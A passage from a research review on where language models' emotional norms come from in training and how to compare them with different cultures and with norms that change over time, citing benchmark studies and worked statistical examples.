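The main number behind this conclusion doesn't show how much of the total suppression came from the penalty or the reward model. The paper says that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative influence on emotional words, but its table of results splits each component's own influence into positive and negative parts. The penalty's influence was 82% negative and 18% positive, and the reward model's was 58% negative and 42% positive.

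The results also conflict with the training objective. The variance was 0.210 before RLHF, and it fell to 0.184 with the penalty weight β at 0.05, 0.121 at 0.1, and 0.073 at 0.2. A heavier penalty should keep a model closer to its starting point, which here was the most emotional version. Krasitskii and colleagues suggest that the penalty suppresses rare words, but it penalizes distance from a model that used those words more freely.

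A further experiment, in which the researchers relaxed the penalty for emotional words only, provides better support. The variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 or 0.167, depending on how far they relaxed it. So the penalty probably contributed in their setup, but relaxing it recovered only part of the lost variance, and the researchers accept that the reward model may also have contributed.

Anyone with access to a reward model can test for raters' taste more directly by giving it pairs of replies that differ only in emotional intensity. If the reward model scores the warm reply at least as high as the flat one, and the finished model still writes flat replies, the raters' preferences are an unlikely cause. This would also be a better test for conversation than the results on summaries, since readers may want emotion in a condolence but not in a summary.

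### Evidence that example answers set a model's values

*Value Drifts* is the most direct challenge to the third link in the hypothesis, that training on raters' judgments fixes their norms in the model. Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed.

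Training on example answers changed the models quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of that stage. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, barely increased neutral replies but raised supportive ones by 15 points. These changes matched the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat replies were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

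Preference training then changed much less. The experiments used three training methods and two popular datasets, one of which was Anthropic's data from 2022. Most shifts were small, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. The shifts were probably small because the chosen and rejected replies usually took the same position, so comparing them couldn't teach a model which side to take.

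To check this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated 9,453 pairs of replies that did take opposite sides. With these pairs, DPO raised a Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points when the chosen replies were supportive, but PPO still hardly changed it. Whether preference training changes a model's values therefore depends on the method and on how much the replies in each pair differ.

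This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis about emotional norms than it first seems. Bhatia and colleagues found that the pairs in the standard datasets differed mostly in length, tone and writing style. They did not measure whether the models' tone changed, but tone is a large part of what raters judge in a condolence. The datasets could therefore contain a good deal of information about warmth, even though they contain almost none about immigration.

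*Gemma Needs Help* supports this reading. Soligo and colleagues paired 280 of Gemma's frustrated replies with calm replies to the same number puzzles, then used DPO to train the model to favour the calm ones. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across their tests, which included conversations unrelated to puzzles. A few hundred pairs were enough because the replies in every pair differed in frustration. The experiment shows that preference training can change how a model expresses emotion. But the researchers used a model's frustration scores to build the pairs, so it doesn't show what ordinary raters have taught models about emotional expression.

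In the October 2026 study, Liu and colleagues also found that a norm learned from example answers can survive preference training that favours neither side. They first gave 11 copies of a Llama model different political leanings through example answers, then trained each copy further on various mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. A second round of example answers brought every copy close to neutral when the data was evenly balanced. Preference training with DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started. DPO removed an extreme leaning only when a clear majority of the answers came from the opposing side.

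A model can favor one culture's emotional style even when the raters' comparisons used to train it favor none. If example answers had taught a model to console in an American style, and the preferences of German and American raters then cancelled out, DPO could leave the American style in place. An auditor who looked only at the comparisons wouldn't find where the style came from.

### When an earlier stage is the likelier source

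Pretraining is the most likely source of a habit when a base model already shows it after a neutral opening, or when models from several developers share it despite different post-training. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports an example. Eight language models and 72 people in the United States judged 270 emotional situations on 17 scales, such as how pleasant a situation was or how much effort it required. The models treated different instances of an emotion as more alike than people did, and separated the emotions more sharply. They also agreed with one another more than groups of people did.

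Six copies of OLMo 3, taken from different points in training, all lacked variety within each emotion. The sharp separation between emotions appeared after a late part of base training that used a lot of reasoning text. Post-training barely changed either trait, although it made the model's answers more decisive, so new raters would probably do little to change a pattern like this. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the Claude study, suggests selecting pretraining text that shows healthy emotional behaviour, such as composed empathy.

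These results concern how models interpret emotions, which may have a different origin from how they reply to them. A widespread view is that models acquire their knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches format and style. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested a related idea with a task unrelated to emotion, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The models' activations contained the information needed to tell the two apart, but the models used it poorly when answering, and post-training made their answers worse on average. In the two models with copies from each stage, this change happened during training on example answers. By analogy, a model could learn both German and American mourning customs in pretraining, and training on example answers could determine which it follows by default.

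Example answers are the likelier source of a habit if it appears during training on them and the answers themselves contain it. Laubrock's results suggest that the examples need not be numerous or closely related to the habit. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data improved a model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgments of chat messages. A search for the source of a condolence style should therefore cover more than the examples about death.

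The examples may also carry another model's norms. WildChat's replies came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues think that model's cautious style explains why their own models became neutral. Liu and colleagues found that such transfer doesn't require relevant examples. They had models with political leanings answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the leanings. So a model can inherit norms from raters its developer never hired, even through examples that express no feeling.

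An auditor with the preference data can check whether preference training is a plausible source by counting how often raters chose the reply with the feature. Suppose 200 pairs about bereavement each include exactly one comforting reply, and raters chose it 104 times. The best-fitting score gap is ln(104/96), or 0.08, and a split this even could easily be chance. If raters chose it 140 times, the gap would be 0.85, as in the earlier example, and preference training would be a plausible source.

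Even then, the count would not reveal the raters' reasons. The surest test is to train the model again from the same starting point with different comparisons. Bhatia and colleagues did this for political positions by swapping the chosen and rejected replies. An equivalent test for emotional norms would start with one model trained on example answers, have raters in two countries judge the same condolences, and train a copy of the model on each country's judgments. If the copies still differed over repeated runs, that would be strong evidence that the raters' norms had passed into the model. None of the experiments described here ran this second test.

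## Comparing a model's emotional norms with those of different cultures

Researchers can compare a model's emotional norms with a population's without knowing which stage of training produced the model's norms. They need answers from the model and from people in that population, and a clear idea of which ability they are testing.

Suppose a user writes, "My manager took credit for my work, so I shouted at her in the meeting." The model may or may not recognise that the user felt angry and perhaps humiliated. It may or may not judge the anger as the user's colleagues would. Its reply also expresses an emotion, such as indignation on the user's behalf or calm concern. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, it could correctly predict that the colleagues would disapprove of the shouting and still express approval in its reply.

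The studies discussed here test emotion recognition in many countries, but judgments of appropriateness and expression in only a few. All of them use ratings or fixed choices, so they offer only indirect evidence of how a model would reply to a particular user.

### Judging when an emotion becomes unacceptable

The Feeling Rules Atlas, by Fan and colleagues, is a set of short scenes, or vignettes, that tests judgments of whether an emotion is appropriate. Each scene addresses the model as "you" and gives it a role, a setting, an event and an emotion of a certain strength, felt in private or in public. There are six settings with two roles in each, one with authority and one without, such as a judge and a defendant. Each role has 11 pairings of an event with an emotion it could plausibly cause, so a loss can lead to sadness or fear but not to pride. The 12 roles, 11 pairings, two audiences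 (private and public) and five intensities from "slightly" to "extremely" give 12 × 11 × 2 × 5 = 1,320 scenes.

In the explicit test, the model labels the feeling "appropriate", "inappropriate" or "depends". In the implicit test, it completes a sentence about how most people in that setting would regard the feeling, with either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The researchers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words:

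s = log P(acceptable) − log P(unacceptable)

implicit disapproval = 1 − σ(s)

If "unacceptable" is three times as probable as "acceptable", implicit disapproval is 75%.

For each combination of role, audience, event and emotion, Fan and colleagues then fitted a curve to the model's answers at the five intensities:

p(i) = σ(α + βi)

Here p is disapproval, i is the intensity from 1 to 5, β sets how steeply disapproval rises, and α shifts the curve left or right. Disapproval reaches 50% at i = −α/β, the threshold where the emotion becomes unacceptable.

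Such curves could reveal a cultural mismatch. In a hypothetical example, the model's curve for a worker's anger in a meeting has α = −3 and β = 1.5, which puts its threshold at 2. People in the user's country have the same β but an α of −6, so their threshold is 4.

| Intensity of anger | Model disapproves | People disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly (1) | 18% | 1% |
| Somewhat (2) | 50% | 5% |
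| Moderately (3) | 82% | 18% |
| Very (4) | 95% | 50% |
| Extremely (5) | 99% | 82% |

The gap is 64 percentage points for moderate anger but only 17 points for slight or extreme anger. A test that used only the mildest and strongest emotions would miss most of the mismatch.

The Atlas has curves for models but none for people in different countries. In the explicit test, the average threshold ranged from 1.52 for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 2.14 for DeepSeek's chat model. These averages leave out combinations in which disapproval never crossed 50% within the five levels, as happened in most combinations for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An audience usually lowered the threshold, in GPT-5's case from an average of 2.49 in private to 1.57 in public. Each explicit curve is based on only five answers, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, so its threshold is approximate.

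Overall disapproval also varied widely. Fan and colleagues ran the implicit test on four of the six models.

| Model | Explicit disapproval | Implicit disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 62.1% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | 38.2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 34.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 31.2% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.5% | Not tested |

Fan and colleagues interpret the gap between DeepSeek's results on the two tests as a sign that a lenient answer can hide a stricter norm. Part of the gap may come from the format, because the implicit test has no "depends" option. Qwen chose "depends" for 16.8% of the vignettes, which is more than its gap of 12 points. DeepSeek chose it for 15.7%, less than half of its gap, so the evidence for a hidden norm is stronger for DeepSeek. The models also have preferences between the two answer words, since implicit disapproval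 was already 42% for Qwen and 51% for DeepSeek with no vignette. In both tests, the model predicts what most people would think, so a gap between them doesn't show that the model would secretly disapprove of an angry user.

As a check, five graduate students labelled 480 of the vignettes. Their agreement was moderate (kappa of 0.54) and lowest for emotions of medium intensity. The models matched the students' majority label 53% (Gemini) to 67% (Claude) of the time. When they differed, every model was more often lenient than harsh, including Llama, so Llama is strict only compared with the other models.

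The paper doesn't report the students' nationalities, and five people couldn't represent several cultures anyway. The vignettes are in English and describe Western courts, hospitals, schools, workplaces, welfare offices and police encounters. The models differ too much for all of them to match one population's norms, but these differences don't show which population each model matches. The developer's country is a poor guide to that. When Fan and colleagues compared which roles and emotions drew the most disapproval, Claude's pattern was closer to that of Qwen, a Chinese model (correlation 0.73), than to that of Llama, another American model (0.59).

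A comparison with more people, again from only one country, gives a different impression of strictness. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 raters how an observer would feel and act after someone broke a social norm. Across 450 everyday scenarios, the observer was either close to the offender, a more distant acquaintance or a stranger. Raters expected strangers to do nothing in 60% of cases, compared with 22% for family and close friends. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted more gossip and confrontation overall than the raters did, although the proprietary models predicted inaction more often when the observer was a stranger.

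The models also predicted some of the gentler feelings less often. Raters thought that people close to an offender would often feel shame or guilt, and these made up about 19% of the emotions they expected, compared with 4–11% of those the models predicted. So the models' answers were more lenient than the students' about what a person may feel, but harsher than the raters' about how others react to wrongdoing. The two studies used different people, models and questions, but an auditor still shouldn't assume that a model whose answers tolerate strong feelings will also predict tolerance from a user's neighbours. Rai and colleagues studied only American norms, so their result shows only a mismatch with Americans.

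### Expressing emotion as a member of a culture

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, tested emotional expression in two cultural groups. Their human data come from an earlier study led by Cristina Salvador, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper. The study's 598 participants (198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans) imagined talking to friends and family about one of four events, such as doing well in an exam or hearing bad news about a relative. They rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions.

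Eight of these were social emotions. Socially engaging emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, strengthen ties with others. Socially disengaging emotions, such as pride and anger, assert a person's individuality. The Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, while the European Americans did the reverse. The University Record, a University of Michigan publication, reports that US participants favoured positive disengaging emotions such as pride, especially when something good had happened to them personally.

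Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the same questions to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. They told each model to answer as a white American, a Mexican or a Chilean, and used Spanish for the Latin American personas. Each model answered every question 190 times for each persona, for a total of 164,160 answers.

All six models rated engaging emotions above disengaging ones for both cultural groups. This matches the Latin American data but contradicts the European American data. After success in an exam, for example, European American participants leaned towards pride and self-esteem, while Gemini and Qwen, answering as European Americans, leaned towards closeness and friendly feelings.

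The models overstated engaging emotions even for the Western group, so the mismatch is not simply a Western default. A model that treated everyone as a European American would have favoured disengaging emotions for all three personas. The models also resembled each other more than they resembled people, with an average correlation of 0.72 between models and 0.47 between models and humans. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that preference training may have taught models to present positive, engaging signals to users. They did not test this, which would require comparing copies of a model from different training stages.

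Each model did reproduce four or five of eight patterns in the human data, by the paper's own scoring. For example, all of them expressed positive emotions more strongly than negative ones, as people in both groups do. There is also no single non-Western style that a model could adopt instead. In a second human study, described in The University Record, Japanese participants expressed less positive emotion than the American and Latin American participants, but more guilt and shame.

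The paper's main text and appendix classify guilt as engaging and anger as disengaging, but its table of emotions reverses them. The text's version fits the definitions, since guilt prompts people to repair relationships and anger prompts them to assert their own goals. The mistake is probably in the table, because the results also treat guilt as engaging and the researchers recovered the original human findings when they applied their method to the human data. If they had used the table's labels in the analysis, the results for negative emotions would be unreliable. The main finding would be less affected, because it depends largely on high ratings for closeness and friendly feelings, which are engaging in both versions.

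The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of points used on the six-point scale:

N = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

where p_k is the share of answers at point k. Someone who always answers 5 has an N of 1, an even split between two points gives 2, and equal use of the whole scale gives 6. Averaged across emotions, European American participants had an N of 4.94, compared with 2.79 for models with that persona. Participants in Mexico and Chile both had 5.26, compared with 3.30 and 3.23 for the models.

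Part of this gap comes from the study's design. The 198 Americans differed in age, temperament and circumstances, while each model received the same short description of an American 190 times. But a model that gives nearly the same answer every time can't represent the range within a country, even if its average is right. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, seldom helped. It greatly increased the variety of Qwen's answers when it answered as a European American, but Qwen's overall agreement with the human patterns fell.

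The language of the prompt had more effect. When the researchers switched the Latin American personas from Spanish to English, overall agreement with the human patterns improved for all six models. Gemini and DeepSeek, which had wrongly rated European Americans as more expressive than Latin Americans, now got the order right. Some of the apparent cultural mismatch may therefore have come from comparing Spanish answers with English ones. Prompt language can't explain why the models misrepresented European Americans, because that persona had English prompts from the start.

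Another test made the models choose which of two emotions they would express more strongly. When answering as European Americans, five models still chose the engaging emotion more often, but only 54% to 69% of the time, and Gemini chose it just 45% of the time. The direction of the mismatch is therefore fairly consistent, but its size depends on how the researchers ask the question.

These results show how models portray the emotional expression of a person from a given country. A model's own manner towards a user from that country may follow different norms. For example, a model that portrays a proud American accurately may not congratulate an American user in the way that user would like.

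### Recognising emotions in more countries

Recognition tests cover more of the world, partly because they are easier to score. The model names the emotion someone would feel, and researchers compare its answer with people's. *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 400 questions about how someone would feel in situations such as leaving a restaurant without tipping the waiter. At least five native speakers in each of six countries (the United States, Mexico, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India) chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the majority choice counted as correct.

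On the tipping question, the majority answer was guilt in the United States, Mexico, Ethiopia and India, but neutral in Germany and the Emirates. GPT-4 answered guilt for all six countries, even though the prompt specified the country of residence. It also predicted anger in all six countries at parents who arrange a marriage without asking, while the majority answer was neutral everywhere except the United States and the Emirates.

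When the prompt named the country, the best score among 11 models was 72% for Germany, 65% for the United States and Mexico, 61% for the Emirates, 54% for Ethiopia and 41% for India. German annotators' majority answer was neutral for 87% of the questions, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 87% for Germany, higher than any model. The same program would have scored 58% for the Emirates, close to the best model's 61%.

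The German labels may not accurately record German feelings either. The majority answer was "neutral" even for news of getting into medical school, which was labelled as joy in the other five countries. Annotators may have interpreted "neutral" differently or answered without much thought. The earlier studies of sympathy cards found Germans more willing than Americans to dwell on sadness, which gives no reason to expect such indifference. A low score can therefore reflect a problem with the human answers as well as with the model.

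Belay and colleagues conclude that naming the country improves accuracy, but the results in their tables are more mixed. Adding the country to English prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy by between zero and six points, depending on the country, while some smaller models became less accurate. The text reports a gain of 21 points for GPT-4 with Hindi prompts, but the tables show 41% accuracy without the country and 40% with it. The experiment offers little support for relying on a nationality instruction as a remedy.

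CEDAR, a larger benchmark, concentrates on situations where cultures are likely to disagree. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of white lanterns, which suggest mourning to people in East Asia but may look peaceful or even festive to others. The benchmark has 1,166 text items and 400 items with images in each of seven languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili), for a total of 10,962. As before, at least five native speakers responded to each item, choosing from 14 emotions.

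Dai and colleagues had three language models predict the emotion for each situation in each language, and kept the situations where the predictions differed between languages. People, not the models, supplied the final labels. But this selection would have missed any cultural difference that none of the three models predicted. The scores also don't measure everyday accuracy, because the benchmark deliberately leaves out situations where the models predicted the same emotion in every language.

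Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average on the text items, 47%, scoring 58% in English and 36% in Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in English and 30% in Japanese. Most of the Chinese models also did better in English than in Chinese. Kimi K2, for example, scored 57% in English and 41% in Chinese. These scores are evidence of an advantage for English speakers on this kind of test, although translation from the English originals could account for part of it. Language is also a rough stand-in for culture, since Spanish and Arabic speakers live in many countries.

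The errors had a direction. To measure it, Dai and colleagues divided emotions by how pleasant and how energetic they are, then calculated

bias = (items the model placed in a group − items people placed there) / all items

Across languages, the models chose energetic emotions such as surprise and anger too often, and quieter ones such as contentment and sadness too rarely. In the Japanese texts, many models chose sadness about 20 percentage points less often than people did, and the gap was similar for embarrassment.

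A preference for energetic emotions resembles the preference for excitement that Tsai found among European Americans. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the energetic emotions here include fear and disgust. A model that overestimates excitement in other people also doesn't necessarily sound excited itself, as Claude's more brooding manner after post-training suggests.

The language of the instructions also affected the scores. On Japanese items with images, Google's Gemma 3 scored 30% with instructions in Japanese, 44% in English and 39% in Arabic. Dai and colleagues suggest that Japanese instructions may strengthen stereotypes about Japan. A simpler possibility is that the model follows instructions less reliably in some languages. Either way, a company can't assume that offering a service in the user's language will make it more accurate about the user's culture.

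Tests of this kind involve two cultures, that of the person who describes an experience and that of the person who interprets it. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) separated the two in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, using 5,250 short descriptions of emotional events, 350 from each of 15 countries. Six models each named the emotion in every description 15 times, once as a person from each country, which produced 472,500 answers. An answer counted as correct if it matched the emotion the writer had reported.

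GPT-4o's accuracy depended far more on the writer's country than on the persona's. Its average accuracy ranged from 62% for events from China to 80% for those from Austria and Malawi, but only from 72% to 75% across the 15 personas. Matching the persona to the writer's country raised accuracy for Chinese events to 67%, but the average across the 15 matched pairs was 74%, the same as for all pairs. Malawi's high score suggests that accuracy doesn't simply depend on whether a country is Western.

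The scoring limits what we can conclude about personas from these figures. The models had to predict what the persona would feel, but an answer counted as correct only if it matched what the writer had felt. If an Indian would feel shame at an event that made a Swedish writer angry, a model that portrayed the Indian accurately would be marked wrong. The small differences between personas could mean that the models ignored the instruction, or that most people would react to these events in much the same way. Across countries, the models often confused guilt with shame and anger with disgust, but they all identified joy easily.

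The descriptions come from students in the 1990s. The models read them in English translation, so poor translation could make one country's events look harder. Turdubaeva and Lee had no recent answers from the same countries to compare with the old ones, so their study doesn't test whether models have fallen behind changing norms. CuLEmo, CEDAR and the study of social emotions also compare populations without tracking how any of them changed.

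Together, these studies support the claim that models fit some populations better than others, but they don't show that a single culture's norms explain every error. Models often recognise emotions best in English, and Turdubaeva and Lee cite research in which models' answers to questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, leaned Western. Yet models with a European American persona misrepresented how European Americans express emotion. Replacing American raters with a more international group might help with only one of these problems.

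### What researchers know about harm to users

These six studies measured disagreement between models' answers and people's. None measured how a model's replies affected users from different cultures, so the harms the researchers describe are inferences from that disagreement, though some are plausible.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that an emotional support chatbot that overexpresses engaging emotions could fail to validate users from individualistic cultures, or seem intrusive to people who expect more reserve. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model with the wrong norms could discourage people from disclosing their feelings, or impose one community's standards on another. They propose future research on the effects on disclosure and seeking help. Neither paper reports a user who stopped confiding in a chatbot for this reason.

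Rai and colleagues infer a less obvious harm. A model asked how neighbours will react to a mistake may predict more anger and confrontation than the neighbours would show. If many people relied on such predictions, they could come to believe that their communities are more punitive than they are. The researchers measured the exaggeration in the predictions but did not test whether anyone believed or acted on them.

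Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite psychological research that links a lack of cultural competence in mental health services to worse care for minority patients. The findings on physicians in Tsai's review also support this link. This evidence from human care makes harm from chatbots more plausible, but people may expect less cultural understanding from a machine, or may tell it what kind of reply they want.

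Errors a model makes on a benchmark lead to harm in emotional support only if the model repeats them in conversation, they change its replies, and those replies leave users worse off than better-matched ones would. A user who feels guilty about not tipping usually says so, and the model doesn't have to guess. Errors are more likely to matter when the user doesn't state the feeling, or when the model has to decide whether to encourage a feeling or question it.

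A direct test would randomly assign people in two countries to different replies to the same kind of message. Take the two condolences from the beginning, one about comforting memories and one about the weight of the loss. Suppose American participants rate how much each reply comforted them at 5.0 and 4.4 out of 7, while German participants give 4.3 and 4.9. The cultural effect is the difference between the two countries' preferences:

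(5.0 − 4.4) − (4.3 − 4.9) = 1.2 points

If both countries had preferred the same reply by 0.6 points, the effect would have been zero, and adapting the reply to the user's country would have gained nothing.

Even a clear difference in these ratings would show only that people found one reply less comforting. To establish harm, researchers would also have to track what users did afterwards, such as whether they kept talking about the loss, turned to friends or sought professional help. They should report the spread of the results as well as the average, because European American participants used almost the whole scale when they rated their own emotional expression. A condolence that suits the average American could therefore still be wrong for many Americans.

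## Testing whether emotional norms have changed since the feedback was collected

A model that matches its users' emotional norms poorly today may have matched them just as poorly when it was released. To show that the model has become outdated, researchers have to measure the same population's norms at least twice and find that they have moved away from the model's. Their chances of finding this depend on how fast emotional norms change.

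### Change over decades and change over months

Peter and Carol Stearns use the word *emotionology* for a society's standards about emotions and their expression, and they trace these standards largely through popular advice literature. In *American Cool*, Stearns (1994) argues that the American middle class gave up its Victorian emotional style between the end of the First World War and mid-century. In the 1890s, leading scientists and educators advised men to make use of their anger. Half a century later, childrearing experts warned parents not to encourage temper in boys, because an angry man was "possessed of a devil". Standards for fear changed too. Stearns writes in *Problems of Historical Causation in Emotions Research* that American soldiers in the Civil War told tales of courage or kept silent, while soldiers a hundred years later felt free to describe vivid fears.

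These changes took decades. Stearns accepts that fads in childrearing advice came and went more quickly, but treats them as variations within the larger shift. For a model that is used for two years, a fad could matter more than the shift if ordinary people followed it. Advice literature is weak evidence of whether they did, since it records what experts recommended. *American Cool* also concentrates on business and professional families, mostly Protestants in the North and West.

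The research on anger also shows how easy it is to misdate a change. Stearns and his co-author expected to find that the decisive change came late in the twentieth century, along with permissive childrearing, but the new themes had begun earlier. An auditor who has the impression that people have become less tolerant of anger since a model's annotation period could make a similar mistake, because the change may have begun before then.

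Surveys can measure such changes more directly. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) repeated a 1974 study in which American students had rated how appropriate behaviours such as arguing, crying, laughing and shouting were in 15 situations, from a job interview to a football game. The 555 American adults surveyed in 2023 used the same scale, from 0 to 9. They rated most of the 14 behaviours in both studies as somewhat less appropriate than the students had, and ratings fell furthest for fighting and arguing. Ratings generally fell more for behaviours that bother bystanders by being loud, aggressive or in the way.

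The 1974 raters were all students, while 38% of the 2023 raters were over 40 and only 54% had a college education. Eriksson and colleagues checked whether this mattered by comparing subgroups of the 2023 raters, such as people above and below 40. The subgroups' average ratings of the behaviours correlated at 0.97 or higher, so the different samples are unlikely to explain why the rating for arguing fell more than most. The correlations are weaker evidence about the general fall in ratings, because they don't depend on each subgroup's overall level. If older people had rated every behaviour exactly one point lower than younger people, the correlation would still have been perfect.

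A larger comparison covers a shorter period. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, compared ratings from 2000–2003 with new ones from 2023–2024. People in 22 societies rated 12 behaviours in ten situations, such as a funeral, a workplace and a bus, on a six-step scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. These are the results for the behaviours closest to emotional expression:

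| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 of 22 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 of 22 |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 9 of 22 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 of 22 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 of 22 |

The change for crying was strikingly consistent and the largest among the 12 behaviours, but it was only about half a step in two decades. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that everyday norms changed little, and that what was inappropriate 20 years ago mostly still is. They used convenience samples with many students, although their main statistical analysis adjusted for age and gender.

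A dislike of nuisance can't explain the whole pattern. The American raters in 2023 gave crying and laughing similar scores for loudness, aggression and taking up space, yet across the 22 societies crying became more acceptable and laughing became slightly less acceptable. Because norms for strong emotions can move in different directions, an auditor has to test each emotion separately.

If acceptance of crying had risen steadily, it would have gained about 0.025 points a year, or 0.05 points during a model's two years in service. That would be very hard to detect. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each person rates one item. The number of people needed in each panel, for an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d at the usual 5% significance level, is

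n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / d²

With d = 0.05, that is roughly 14,000 people per panel. But two surveys 20 years apart can't show that a change was steady. Most of the change could have happened within a few years, or ratings could have risen and then partly fallen back.

Opinions can change within months in response to events. Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, used ten rounds of a German survey that asked people to name the country's most important problem. Between November 2019 and spring 2020, as COVID-19 spread, health policy surged to become the most common answer. This shift in political priorities during an emergency does not show how fast people revise their views on comforting the bereaved.

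The same study shows why an auditor can't replace missing survey data by asking a model to answer as of an earlier date. Ma and colleagues gave the models the month and year of each survey round tested and a description of the respondent. Meta's Llama 2 followed the surge but exaggerated it. In spring 2020, about 92% of its answers concerned health policy, and its answers varied less than people's, with an entropy of 0.58 compared with 2.02. Google's Gemma mentioned COVID-19 in 42% of its answers for November 2019, before the outbreak.

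### A test with repeated panels

A direct test keeps the model and the questions the same and compares people from the annotation period with people today. Suppose a user writes that he shouted at his brother over dinner, and a chatbot replies that his anger is understandable. In 2023, when the developer is collecting its feedback, a panel of 400 people judges whether this reply is appropriate, and 70% approve. In 2026, a comparable panel of 400 judges the same reply, and 55% approve. The margin of error for the change, at 95% confidence, is

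1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/400 + 0.55 × 0.45/400) ≈ 0.07

Approval has fallen by 15 points, give or take about 7. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance in who was selected for the panel.

The model also judges the reply many times, and approves 72% of the time in both years. Its error was 2 points in 2023, well within the margin of error for a panel of that size, and is 17 points in 2026. The model has become outdated on this item without changing. To be sure that it hasn't changed, the auditor needs a saved copy of the model and the exact instructions and settings from the first test. A company can change a chatbot's standing instructions or underlying model without changing the chatbot's name, and the comparison would then mix changes in the model with changes in people.

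Running the test in several countries separates ageing from cultural mismatch. The rows below add two imaginary countries to the example:

| Country | People who approve, 2023 | People who approve, 2026 | Model approves | Error, 2023 | Error, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' country | 70% | 55% | 72% | 2 points | 17 points |
| Second country | 50% | 50% | 72% | 22 points | 22 points |
| Third country | 88% | 75% | 72% | 16 points | 3 points |

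In 2026 the model fits the second country worst, but it has not become outdated there, because its error was the same from the start. In the third country, norms have changed and the model fits better than before. A survey from 2026 alone would show three errors of different sizes, but not how the norms or the errors had changed.

The panels must also be similar in composition, or the auditor must correct for the difference. Suppose half of the 2023 panel was under 40, compared with 80% of the 2026 panel:

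| Age group | Approval in 2023 | Approval in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 62% | 53% |
| 40 and over | 78% | 63% |
| Whole panel | 70% | 55% |

With the two age groups weighted equally in both years, approval in 2026 is 58%, so the fall is 12 points and the model's error is 14. The other 3 points of the unadjusted fall came from recruiting a younger panel. Auditors should adjust in the same way for other traits that affect the answers, such as education or religion, but not for year of birth. If each generation is less tolerant of anger than the one before, a population's norms change as older people die and younger ones grow up. Matching the panels by age keeps that change in the result, but matching by year of birth would remove it.

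Asking some people the same question again after a week or two gives an estimate of noise. Norms will hardly have changed in that time, so any movement in the panel's average comes from chance, mood or inattention. Individuals may change their answers quite often without affecting the average, as long as the changes cancel out. Random answering is more of a problem because it pulls every percentage towards 50. If a quarter of the 2026 panel answered at random and everyone else still approved at the old rate, approval would be

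0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 50% = 65%

That is a fall of 5 points with no change in norms. Three quarters of the panel would have to answer at random to produce the whole 15-point fall, and the repeated questions would reveal that. The repeated questions would also help an auditor distinguish a change in norms from a drop in consistency like the one that the students labelling Setswana tweets showed within a few months.

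Control items can show whether a panel has become stricter about everything. If approval of a plain answer about train times also fell by 10 points, most of the 15-point fall would probably have nothing to do with anger. If the auditor tests 40 items with a 5% threshold for each, about two would appear to have changed even if none had, so the auditor should choose the important items in advance or apply a stricter threshold.

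The earlier panel is the hardest part to obtain, because a 2023 panel can't be recruited now. Raters' stored judgments are a poor substitute. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, so any gap between their judgments and those of the public today could already have existed when the feedback was collected. People also don't reliably remember what they used to approve of. The best solution is for developers to survey a panel of ordinary people while they collect feedback, then keep the questions, the anonymous answers and a record of how they recruited the panel.

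### Which period's opinions models match best

Researchers have compared models with surveys from different periods, but mainly on opinions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, using the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about subjects such as religion, politics and gender roles since 1981. The paper examines differences between countries and between survey periods, as well as the effect of the prompt's language.

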